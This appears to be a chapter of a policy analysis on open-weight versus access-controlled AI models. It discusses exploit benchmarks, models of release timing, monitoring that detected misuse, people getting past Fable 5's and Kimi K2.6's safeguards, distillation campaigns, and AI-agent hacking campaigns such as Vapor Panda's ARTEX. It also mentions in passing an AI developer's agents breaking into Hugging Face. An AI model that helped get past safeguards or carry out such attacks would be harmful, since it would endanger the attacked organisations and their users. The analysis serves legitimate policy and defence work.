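One of their tests measured how far a model could get towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average scores as 76.2% for the leading American models, 32.2% for K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none.

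For many attackers, the relevant comparison for K3 is the best open model they already had, not the closed American models. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. An attacker whom those models refuse gains only K3's improvement over the best open model, which on this test is 7.8 percentage points over GLM-5.2.

K3 also attempted The Last Ones, averaging 17 of the 32 steps and completing the whole attack in one run out of ten. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Though low, K3's success rate may be enough for a criminal. If each attempt on a similar network had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who attacked ten networks would have a 65% chance of breaking into at least one. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the chance against most real companies should be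 lower.

Some attackers can't afford the hardware to run K3. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips, which would cost $1.6 million at the $25,000 per chip assumed earlier for running Llama. An attacker can rent a hosted copy instead, but the host might notice the misuse and cut off access. Other open models are much cheaper to use. UK AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was less capable.

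A model can score well on benchmarks without being useful in practice. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the commercial analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the excitement over its release in January 2025. But they think K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If attackers have had the same experience, open models in 2025 lagged further behind closed ones in usable harmful capabilities than benchmarks suggested, and that lag has since shrunk.

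Even a model well behind the best can be good enough for a serious attack. Mozilla publishes repairs to Firefox's code before users receive them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 work out the flaws from these repairs for six recent releases of the browser. It built attacks that could read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords as soon as a web page loaded. Each took about $1,000 of computing. Closed models may have been months ahead of GLM-5.3, but that did not protect Firefox's users from these attacks.

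Open models may also have cut short the head start that Anthropic gave defenders by withholding Mythos Preview. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that similarly capable models had arrived. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to need another six to twelve months to reach that level, but attackers need only one company to publish such a model. If the comparison is right, the small organisations that Anthropic admitted in October had no head start. However, Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Barry's estimated lag of six or seven months is less alarming, because it would put GLM-5.3 level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

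### Whom withholding delays

Commey's model separates three groups, whereas a single lag doesn't distinguish between attackers or account for what defenders lose while they wait. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if a developer withholds a model. They might steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers act only when access is cheap and easy. The defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many of whom lack the money or contacts to find a substitute.

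Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding an adequate substitute stays constant over time and does not depend on what the other groups find. A group either has the capability or lacks it. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has none after t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Publishing the model would give the group a useful capability, q, immediately. The expected capability that publication adds at time t is therefore

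ΔC = q × e<sup>−λt</sup>.

Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 per year for defenders. These correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. He treats the rate for opportunistic attackers as close to zero. The table covers the year ahead and sets q to 1 for every group to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Group | λ | Chance of having a substitute after a year | Capability that publication adds |
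|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

Withholding the model denies more capability to defenders than to sophisticated attackers. When the model is equally useful to both, this happens whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, publication would add about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. Publication can also help attackers more when they find substitutes faster, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

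But publication adds most to the opportunists, who had no other way to get the capability. Commey therefore multiplies each group's gain by the good or harm it does with a unit of capability, and adds a penalty for being unable to recall the model's weights. Suppose that penalty is zero, and that a unit lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated attackers cause. The defenders' advantage over sophisticated attackers in the table is 0.11 (0.50 minus 0.39). Publication then reduces harm only if a unit lets opportunists do less than about a ninth as much damage as it lets sophisticated attackers do. That may be true of attacks on power grids, which take skill and organisation, but it is harder to believe of fake sexual images.

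Commey applies the same approach to a head start for selected defenders. It succeeds only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders finish at rate μ, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at rate λ<sub>S</sub>, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>).

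With Commey's starting values (μ = 2.5 and λ<sub>S</sub> = 0.95), a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, the same head start succeeds 11% of the time, and making it unlimited would hardly raise that figure. Defenders may well be slow in open-source software, where by November maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

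Commey also compares four policies over 2,048 combinations of values. Publication with default safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, a head start followed by publication in 31.3%, permanent hosted access in 18.3%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges of values instead of estimating them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Widening the ranges raised the share for hosted access to 32.3%, and narrowing them lowered it to 7.7%. Hosted access tended to do best where opportunists would do a lot of damage and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes.

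Nobody has measured the rates all this depends on. The lag estimates can't supply them because they show when a comparable model was released, not when a particular group could use it. Commey acknowledges that treating the groups' searches as independent is also a problem. When Moonshot published K3's weights, attackers and defenders could download them on the same day. If most substitutes arrive that way, withholding a model delays both groups until the same date. It delays defenders longer only where attackers have another advantage, such as stolen weights, more chips or a willingness to break the terms of service. Hugging Face was at this kind of disadvantage in July, when closed models refused to analyse the attack on its servers.

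### The gpt-oss release

OpenAI faced this kind of decision in August 2025, before it published its open-weight gpt-oss models. The marginal risk of a release depends on what other developers have already released, and by then DeepSeek and Moonshot had released strong open models. OpenAI assumed that somebody would fine-tune gpt-oss for harm, so its researchers did so first to find out how capable the worst version would be in biology and hacking, and how much it would add to what people could already get. The company had recommended this kind of testing in its comment to the American government.

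*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises some of the biological results, including a test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that laboratory workers rarely write down. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

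OpenAI accepted that gpt-oss might add some biological capability to what open models already offered, but published the models partly because it judged the addition small. The versions its researchers trained for harm also performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had not rated as high risk in biology or cybersecurity.

The comparison with o3 only weakly supports the decision, because OpenAI could monitor how people used o3 and close their accounts, so its abilities were not freely available to attackers. The comparison with R1-0528 and Kimi K2 is more relevant, but it considers only what the models can do and not who can run them. According to Commey, gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The two Chinese models were several times larger. An attacker with one such chip and a reason to avoid hosted services might therefore have gained more from gpt-oss than the scores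 suggest.

Zhang thinks developers should specify the attacker before they test a model. His scheme covers the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A well-funded laboratory that already runs Kimi K2 gains almost nothing from gpt-oss, while a graduate student working alone might gain a good deal, so the marginal risk of the same release can differ by attacker. Zhang also quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

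### One release or a rule for the field

OpenAI could cite Moonshot's earlier release when it published gpt-oss. Moonshot now has its own policy on such releases. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that in October 2026 the company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the company's unverified figures, this lowered the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%, which was still better than its predecessor's.

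Moonshot's aim is less strict than it sounds. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, a developer could follow the rule and still give everyone capabilities that Anthropic and OpenAI had reserved for vetted defenders. If it includes only open models, the rule would let each developer match the capabilities of the last release, and small differences in how they test could gradually raise the level that is openly available.

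If every developer excuses its own release by pointing to the others, no release ever counts as harmful. To prevent this, Shevlane and Dafoe advised researchers to ignore what others might publish and ask what rule they would want for the whole field. Henry Papadatos, director of the safety organisation SaferAI, proposes such a rule in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He argues that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week as ransomware gangs can. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, defends openness by arguing that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this claim overstated.

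Shevlane and Dafoe are right that a rule for the whole field would achieve a lot, despite the usual objection that one developer's restraint does not bind its rivals. Suppose five developers could each publish a dangerous model this year, and four of them each have an even chance of doing so. If the fifth holds back, there is only a 6% chance that nobody publishes, so it gives up the benefits of publishing and almost certainly fails to prevent the harm. But if all five followed a rule that reduced each one's chance of publishing to 10%, there would be a 59% chance that nobody published.

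Which argument should decide a case depends first on whether the rival model is already public. Once people have downloaded an equally dangerous model, no rule can recall it, and withholding another mainly deprives defenders. But the rival model must have the same dangerous skill, and the same attackers must be able to use it. K3, for example, is a poor substitute for a model that runs on one chip because it needs more than one.

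The objection is weaker when the rival release is only a forecast. Even if the forecast is correct, waiting avoids the harm that publication would cause before the rival's release. In the voice example, publication added 42 units of harm a year, so publishing four months before a rival would add 14. The forecast may also be wrong, or may come true only because each developer expects the others to publish and decides not to wait.

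A field-wide rule works best when few developers can build the model and each can see what the others do. This was roughly the situation after GPT-3, when the few companies with comparable models kept them closed. By 2026 several Chinese companies were publishing strong models, and an agreement among American developers could not stop them. A rule would have needed China's cooperation, which became a little more plausible when the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware.

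A developer that can't secure such an agreement can still withhold a dangerous model until a real substitute is public. It then holds back for as long as the others do, and defenders still get access to the capability once someone else has published. OpenAI came close to this policy with gpt-oss, since it compared the models with others that people could already download. But it accepted a small increase in risk, and the next developer could use gpt-oss as its baseline and add a little more.

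## Do access controls hold?

Developers that withhold a model's weights often sell access to the model instead. This protects people only if a hosted model is harder to misuse than a downloaded one. Determined users can get past a hosted model's safeguards, and anyone who downloads a model can remove them. The case for structured access therefore rests on the developer's ability to respond after a safeguard fails. The developer may notice the misuse, close the account, and repair or withdraw the model, provided nobody has copied it in the meantime.

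### What monitoring has found

OpenAI could not see what people did with their own copies of GPT-2, but it could check the requests they sent to GPT-3. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors and had found a wider range of misuse than it had prepared for. It had expected political disinformation, and malware from its coding model, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

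OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because it worried that propagandists would use it to write long articles. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater danger. It might have kept guarding against long articles if it had not seen how customers used the model.

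In about twenty months of public reporting to October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that misused its models, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Their activities included scams, hacking, covert propaganda and governments' attempts to control their populations. OpenAI judged that these groups were using AI to speed up familiar methods and had gained no new offensive abilities from its models.

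Monitoring can also reveal how a group works. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a propaganda operation whose members had ChatGPT edit their internal work reports. Those reports showed OpenAI some of the precautions the group took to avoid discovery. But a developer sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a group may use different companies' models for different parts of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the company began investigating a Cambodian scam network only after a lead from WhatsApp.

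Google's evidence of misuse includes attacks that investigators studied from the victims' side. RUSI cites a Google report from May 2026 about criminals who were preparing to attack many targets through a previously unknown software flaw. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used AI to help develop the exploit.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Several had done serious damage or made real progress with Claude's help.

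| Operation | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | It took email records from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| Chinese dating-app studio | It ran more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
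| Weapons developers in northern Yemen | They wrote guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |

These cases show how little time monitoring may have. In one ShinyHunters attack, the criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so an alert the next morning would have been too late. In another case, the attackers spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim. Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they do not show how quickly it catches an ordinary offender.

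The dating apps show a different problem. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and nothing in a conversation revealed that the customer believed he was paying to talk to a real woman. A filter that reads one exchange at a time has the same trouble here as with the twenty cheerful kettle reviews. Anthropic could recognise the fraud only by looking at the whole operation.

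Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. The total is a poor measure of how many people misused Claude, because some bans were for using it from an unsupported country and a single organisation can open thousands of accounts. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. Some people who never appealed may also have been innocent.

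### The biology cases

The September report also described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first company to publish such evidence about its own platform. CBS News points out that Anthropic could do so partly because its models run on a system it oversees.

In May 2026 a safety filter blocked requests for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that might make it spread more easily and evade immunity. They planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a reselling service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not operate. It closed the accounts, but the service's operator returned within days and later sent sensitive requests to other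 companies' more permissive models.

Filters also limited a researcher who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with older, weaker models. Anthropic thought these models had given mainly clerical help with data and study design.

Claude gave more help in the other cases. A customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The draft took about an hour, and the filters allowed it because the proposed work would have weakened a virus. Two researchers working on toxins also met little resistance. Their projects could have led to painkillers or other medicines as well as poisons, and Anthropic had designed the filter to stop novices from making known weapons.

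Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries. The cases are therefore better evidence about access controls than about the danger of an attack. The filters worked in the narrow areas they were built for, but the rules on who could use Claude failed repeatedly. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users. That seems right for research that a filter cannot classify, though verification will have to work better than Anthropic's regional restrictions did.

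Closing an account can't undo what the user has already gained. The weapons developers in Yemen had built a simulation toolkit that would keep working without Claude. Controls on customers also don't restrict an AI developer's own agents, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A developer that hosts its model can also withdraw it from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners.

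On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. The model had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

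The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, after nearly three weeks. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

The suspension probably kept very little from attackers. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The order did not apply to any of these models. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the company disputed the grounds for the order from the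 start. But outsiders with access to the Amazon report could repeat these tests, so the claim is easier to check than most of what Anthropic reports about misuse.

The new filter was the more useful result, and Anthropic could have added it while Fable 5 was still running. Withdrawing the model in the meantime made sense only if the technique gave people a dangerous capability they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale for such failures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One of its four criteria measures marginal risk, or how far a failure takes the user beyond existing tools. The others are how many tasks the technique works for, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily people can find the technique.

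A developer that has published a model's weights cannot make even this small repair to copies people already have. The security firm Mindgard got past the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 and told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and received no reply.

Stronger safeguards seem to have pushed misuse towards weaker models. Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos models in its September cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because those models had been available for less time and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

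### Copying a model through its answers

Structured access is also supposed to stop outsiders from rebuilding a model. Rivals can get around the restriction by training their own model on the original's answers (distillation). B2B News' *Anthropic alleges Claude misuse by three Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts. By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and given counts for five.

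| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic closed one large group of accounts, Alibaba switched to another. Limits on each account raise the cost of distillation, but evidently not enough to deter a large company.

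Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and it has also asked governments to act against distillation. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* says a White House memo in April similarly accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. Even if every count is accurate, the number of exchanges does not measure how much ability the copiers gained.

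The most troubling allegation concerns GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that later built working attacks on Firefox in a test. Anthropic says that Z.ai, before releasing GLM-5.3, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable 5 but gave up because of that model's safeguards. Z.ai then reportedly turned to another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. If this is true, a closed model helped to train an open one that anybody can now download. Z.ai might still have reached the same level by other means, perhaps later.

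Blocking questions about hacking or biology may not stop people from copying a model's dangerous abilities by training another model on its answers. In Anthropic's research, a model trained on a stronger model's answers could gain dangerous abilities even when few of the answers concerned those subjects, because it learned more general reasoning skills. The original's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

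Anthropic now requires some suspicious users to prove their identity, and Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. The summaries are less useful for training a rival model, but they also give honest researchers less to study. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to approved users. So far, vetting customers appears to have protected its models better than letting anyone sign up and watching for abuse.

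### Stolen weights

A thief who took a model's weights could bypass every control on its use. There is good evidence that spies are interested in AI companies, but much less that they have stolen a leading model. CrowdStrike's study of the year to March 2026 found that foreign governments and criminals targeted technology more than any other industry. Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike considered AI businesses valuable targets but did not name the companies attacked. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the findings.

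Structured access prevents leaks like that of Meta's first Llama models, because outside researchers never receive the weights. But it makes the developer's own computers a more attractive target.

### Attacks with downloadable models

CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a hacking group linked to China, attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October 2026. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* lists foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence and semiconductor organisations among the targets. The hackers used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an attack among several AI agents. ARTEX ran mostly on an open-weight DeepSeek model.

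CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations' systems. It later told CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, a figure that includes intrusions it inferred with moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The agents could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person typing, but a human operator still directed them in Chinese.

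It is less clear how much the attack depended on open weights. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", and the hackers could have used DeepSeek's model through a hosted service. The host might then have been able to see the requests and cut them off, which nobody could have done if the hackers ran the model on their own computers. ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies are still circulating, so publishing the attack program was as irreversible as publishing a model.

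Other evidence is also hard to tie to downloaded weights. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports an estimate by the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. OODA Loop's article of the same title reports that DeepSeek's models were popular with hackers, but that TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used. Alger (2026) reports that the security company ThreatDown found 6,644 public models labelled as unrestricted, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. These downloads show demand for such models but don't measure harm, since a novelist or a security researcher might also want a model that doesn't refuse requests.

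Most documented misuse has involved closed models, but they are also much easier to monitor. Suppose 100 groups misuse hosted models and another 100 misuse downloaded ones. If investigators detect and report 40 of the first 100 and 5 of the second, hosted models will look eight times as dangerous even though the amount of misuse is the same.

Records that attackers expose by mistake offer a fairer comparison, because finding them does not depend on a developer's monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a *WIRED* report on four groups that had left their AI systems open on the internet. The groups had mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's models. Cisco's security researchers studied chat logs exposed by other hackers, who also relied mainly on closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal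 evolving tactics* (2026).

These attackers apparently thought better or more convenient models were worth the risk that a company would notice them. But they were careless enough to leave their records on an open server, and careful attackers may be more likely to run a model privately. The logs also date from August or earlier, when GLM-5.3 had just come out or was not yet available. As open models improve, attackers will have less reason to accept the risk of using a hosted one.

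### Safeguards meant to survive a download

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies that run open-weight models to add their own filters, usage limits and human supervision. They warn that once others hold the weights, a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Even well-meaning changes, such as compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware, can weaken its built-in protections without making it worse at its tasks. The added filters may stop a company's staff or customers from misusing its copy, but an attacker with a private copy will not install them.

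A safeguard survives a download only if it limits what the model itself is able to do. Developers can try to do this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with hacking material for Kimi K3.1 Pro. By the company's own scores, the model's failure rate on its hacking test then doubled, but it still succeeded four times out of five. Ding and Anderson report that recent Chinese models are weaker at attack but better at defense, which would be valuable if the two skills can be separated.

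Moonshot's scores describe the model as published. To measure what an attacker could turn it into, a tester could train two models that differ only in whether their data includes the dangerous material. The tester would then give both the same amount of further training on that material and record how much the filtered model needs to catch up. Testing both with reference documents at hand would show whether the filtered model can look up what it never learned. Comparing them on ordinary work would show what honest users lose from the filtering. OpenAI did part of this before releasing gpt-oss, by training it for harmful uses.

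Filtering may work better for biology than for hacking. Some biological work depends on specialised facts that a developer can leave out, but a model that writes and repairs software well already has much of what it needs to attack software. Anthropic found that dangerous abilities can come from general reasoning, which suggests that filtering has limits in both fields.

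## Who decides, and who is shut out?

A developer that can refuse customers, close accounts and withdraw a model has power over everyone who depends on that model. Some critics of structured access fear that a few companies will govern a technology that nearly everybody uses. Others complain that the same controls keep out researchers and people defending their own computers.

### The objection to private control

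Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, made the case for releasing GPT-2 in a 2019 post on the site, without taking a side. He did take a side in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developers of the most capable models.

Howard starts from the claim that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, won't be used for harm. The only way to be sure, he argues, is to keep people away from the model itself and offer them a limited service. But those who hold the full model can fine-tune it, study its internals and use it to build a better one. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they will too. Howard expected large companies and governments to train their own models, at about $100 million each, and criminals to steal them. Everyone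 else would be "have-nots", who reach AI only through "narrow portals". A company whose secret model supplied most of the public's information could also shape what people believe.

Several academics share the worry. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues warned that keeping AI closed might concentrate power more than ever before under capitalism, though they accepted that open models might be easier to misuse. Howard also cites Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis of a market with only a few developers. If most products rely on the same model, one flaw can affect them all, and an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects for one job may be rejected everywhere. Chatham House, a British policy institute, published an argument that only decentralised access can reduce the concentration of power.

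Howard argued against a law restricting who may develop or publish a model, whereas Shevlane described something a company can choose to do. As long as other developers are free to publish, a customer whom one company refuses can go elsewhere. By 2026 strong open models trailed closed ones by months, so what Howard feared had not happened. His warning fits the newest capabilities better, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose which defenders got their best hacking models first.

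His argument also contains a tension, because he thinks weights are so easy to copy that control will fail, yet he expects control to create a lasting elite. He resolves this by counting thieves among the elite, while law-abiding people stay outside. That requires stolen weights to circulate privately, but when Meta's first Llama models leaked, anyone could find the link.

Howard would instead regulate harmful uses, protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and make people disclose when they connect AI to critical systems. A regulator can enforce such rules against a hospital or a bank, but the rules do much less to stop an anonymous attacker abroad, which is the threat structured access is meant to address.

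### Freedom, power and handcuffs

Shevlane anticipated the charge that structured access centralises control, and his first reply uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between freedom and power. Publishing a voice model's weights gives a speech therapist the freedom to use the model as she likes. But it gives her no power over how a fraudster uses it, and it removes the point at which somebody could have enforced a common rule. Shevlane therefore separates two meanings of "democratising" AI: letting many people use the technology, and letting them collectively influence how developers design and deploy it. Open release achieves the first but can undermine the second.

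This is right about open release, but customers of a hosted model have no vote either. As Lawfare explains, Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose those topics. Shevlane accepts that the power stays with the developer unless structured access is part of a wider system of governance. His reply rebuts one argument for openness, but it is not an argument for leaving these decisions to companies.

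His reply leaves out that open weights also give users what Hohfeld called an immunity, which means that nobody else has the power to change their position. A person with a downloaded model can keep using it after the developer raises its prices, tightens its rules or goes out of business. A newspaper in a country on bad terms with Washington might value that more than a vote on the rules.

Shevlane's second reply is that wide availability may mostly help people who are already powerful. He compares AI to handcuffs. Letting anyone buy handcuffs helps the police, who have the legal power to make arrests, but it doesn't give that power to everyone else. Similarly, an employee cannot put the boss under AI surveillance. Shevlane adds that structured access could restrain the powerful, for example if a developer refused to serve a government that wanted to use AI for repression.

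Writers with no stake in structured access have made related points. *Open for Business* (2023), a study of the politics behind open AI, found that even the most open systems do not by themselves ensure democratic access or meaningful competition. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), writing in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, warn that large technology companies can use openness to entrench their power, but also credit it with helping outsiders oversee AI.

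The handcuffs analogy fits surveillance better than it fits a general model, because nobody needs legal authority to write code or check a contract. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the financial company Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. Revolut already has power, so this is poor evidence that openness helps the weak, but it does show that open models can let a customer avoid its suppliers' prices.

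Howard could also answer that the powerful do well under either arrangement, because they can train their own models or negotiate better access. The important question is then how much everyone else loses when only hosted models are available, which neither he nor Shevlane measured.

### How far public bodies have taken over

Shevlane's third reply is the strongest, because he concedes the problem and proposes a remedy. He thought governments could stop developers from undermining the rules on how people may use AI, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. They could go further and set standards for who gets which capability, or require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. Independent civil society bodies could set the standards instead.

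In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, which showed that a government can shut off access to a model within days of its release. The order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, according to Gizmodo's *Cybersecurity Experts Are Baffled by Trump's Ban of Anthropic's New AI Models*.

Defenders were among those who lost out. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order. One person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that a blunt restriction could slow patching and push people towards less transparent workarounds. Anthropic agreed that governments should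 be able to block a deployment, but the security company Snyk pointed out that the government had not described how it reached its decision.

Most of what Shevlane proposed is still missing. Britain's advice on user tiers and appeals is voluntary, and the European code mentions staged access only as one possible safeguard. Anthropic reviews applications for its most restricted tier with the US government, but companies otherwise set their own conditions for access, and Anthropic hears appeals against its own bans. Governments have gained some power to stop access, while companies still make the everyday decisions about whom to admit. A public body with published criteria would answer the centralisation objection better than either of these arrangements. The June order suggests that public control without such criteria can be as opaque as private control and harder to escape.

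### What researchers can study

A researcher with ordinary API access can send a model thousands of questions to measure how often it gives dangerous instructions, or whether its advice changes with the user's nationality. But she can't tell whether a model that refuses to help lacks the ability or has only been trained to refuse, and she may not know whether her test questions were in its training data.

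Bucknall and Trager wanted developers to give each project only the access its research required, which they called minimal sufficient access. To make this practical, they divided access into five types. The questions in the last column are examples.

| Type of access | What the researcher can do | A question it could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send inputs automatically, read the outputs and their probabilities, and change how the model picks each word | How often does the model make up a legal case? |
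| Fine-tuning | Train the model further, on chosen examples or towards a chosen goal | Can someone restore an ability that safety training suppressed? |
| Inspecting | Look at the weights and at the model's internal activity on a given input | Does the model process test questions differently from real ones? |
| Modifying | Change the weights or the internal activity | Does the behaviour stop when one part is switched off? |
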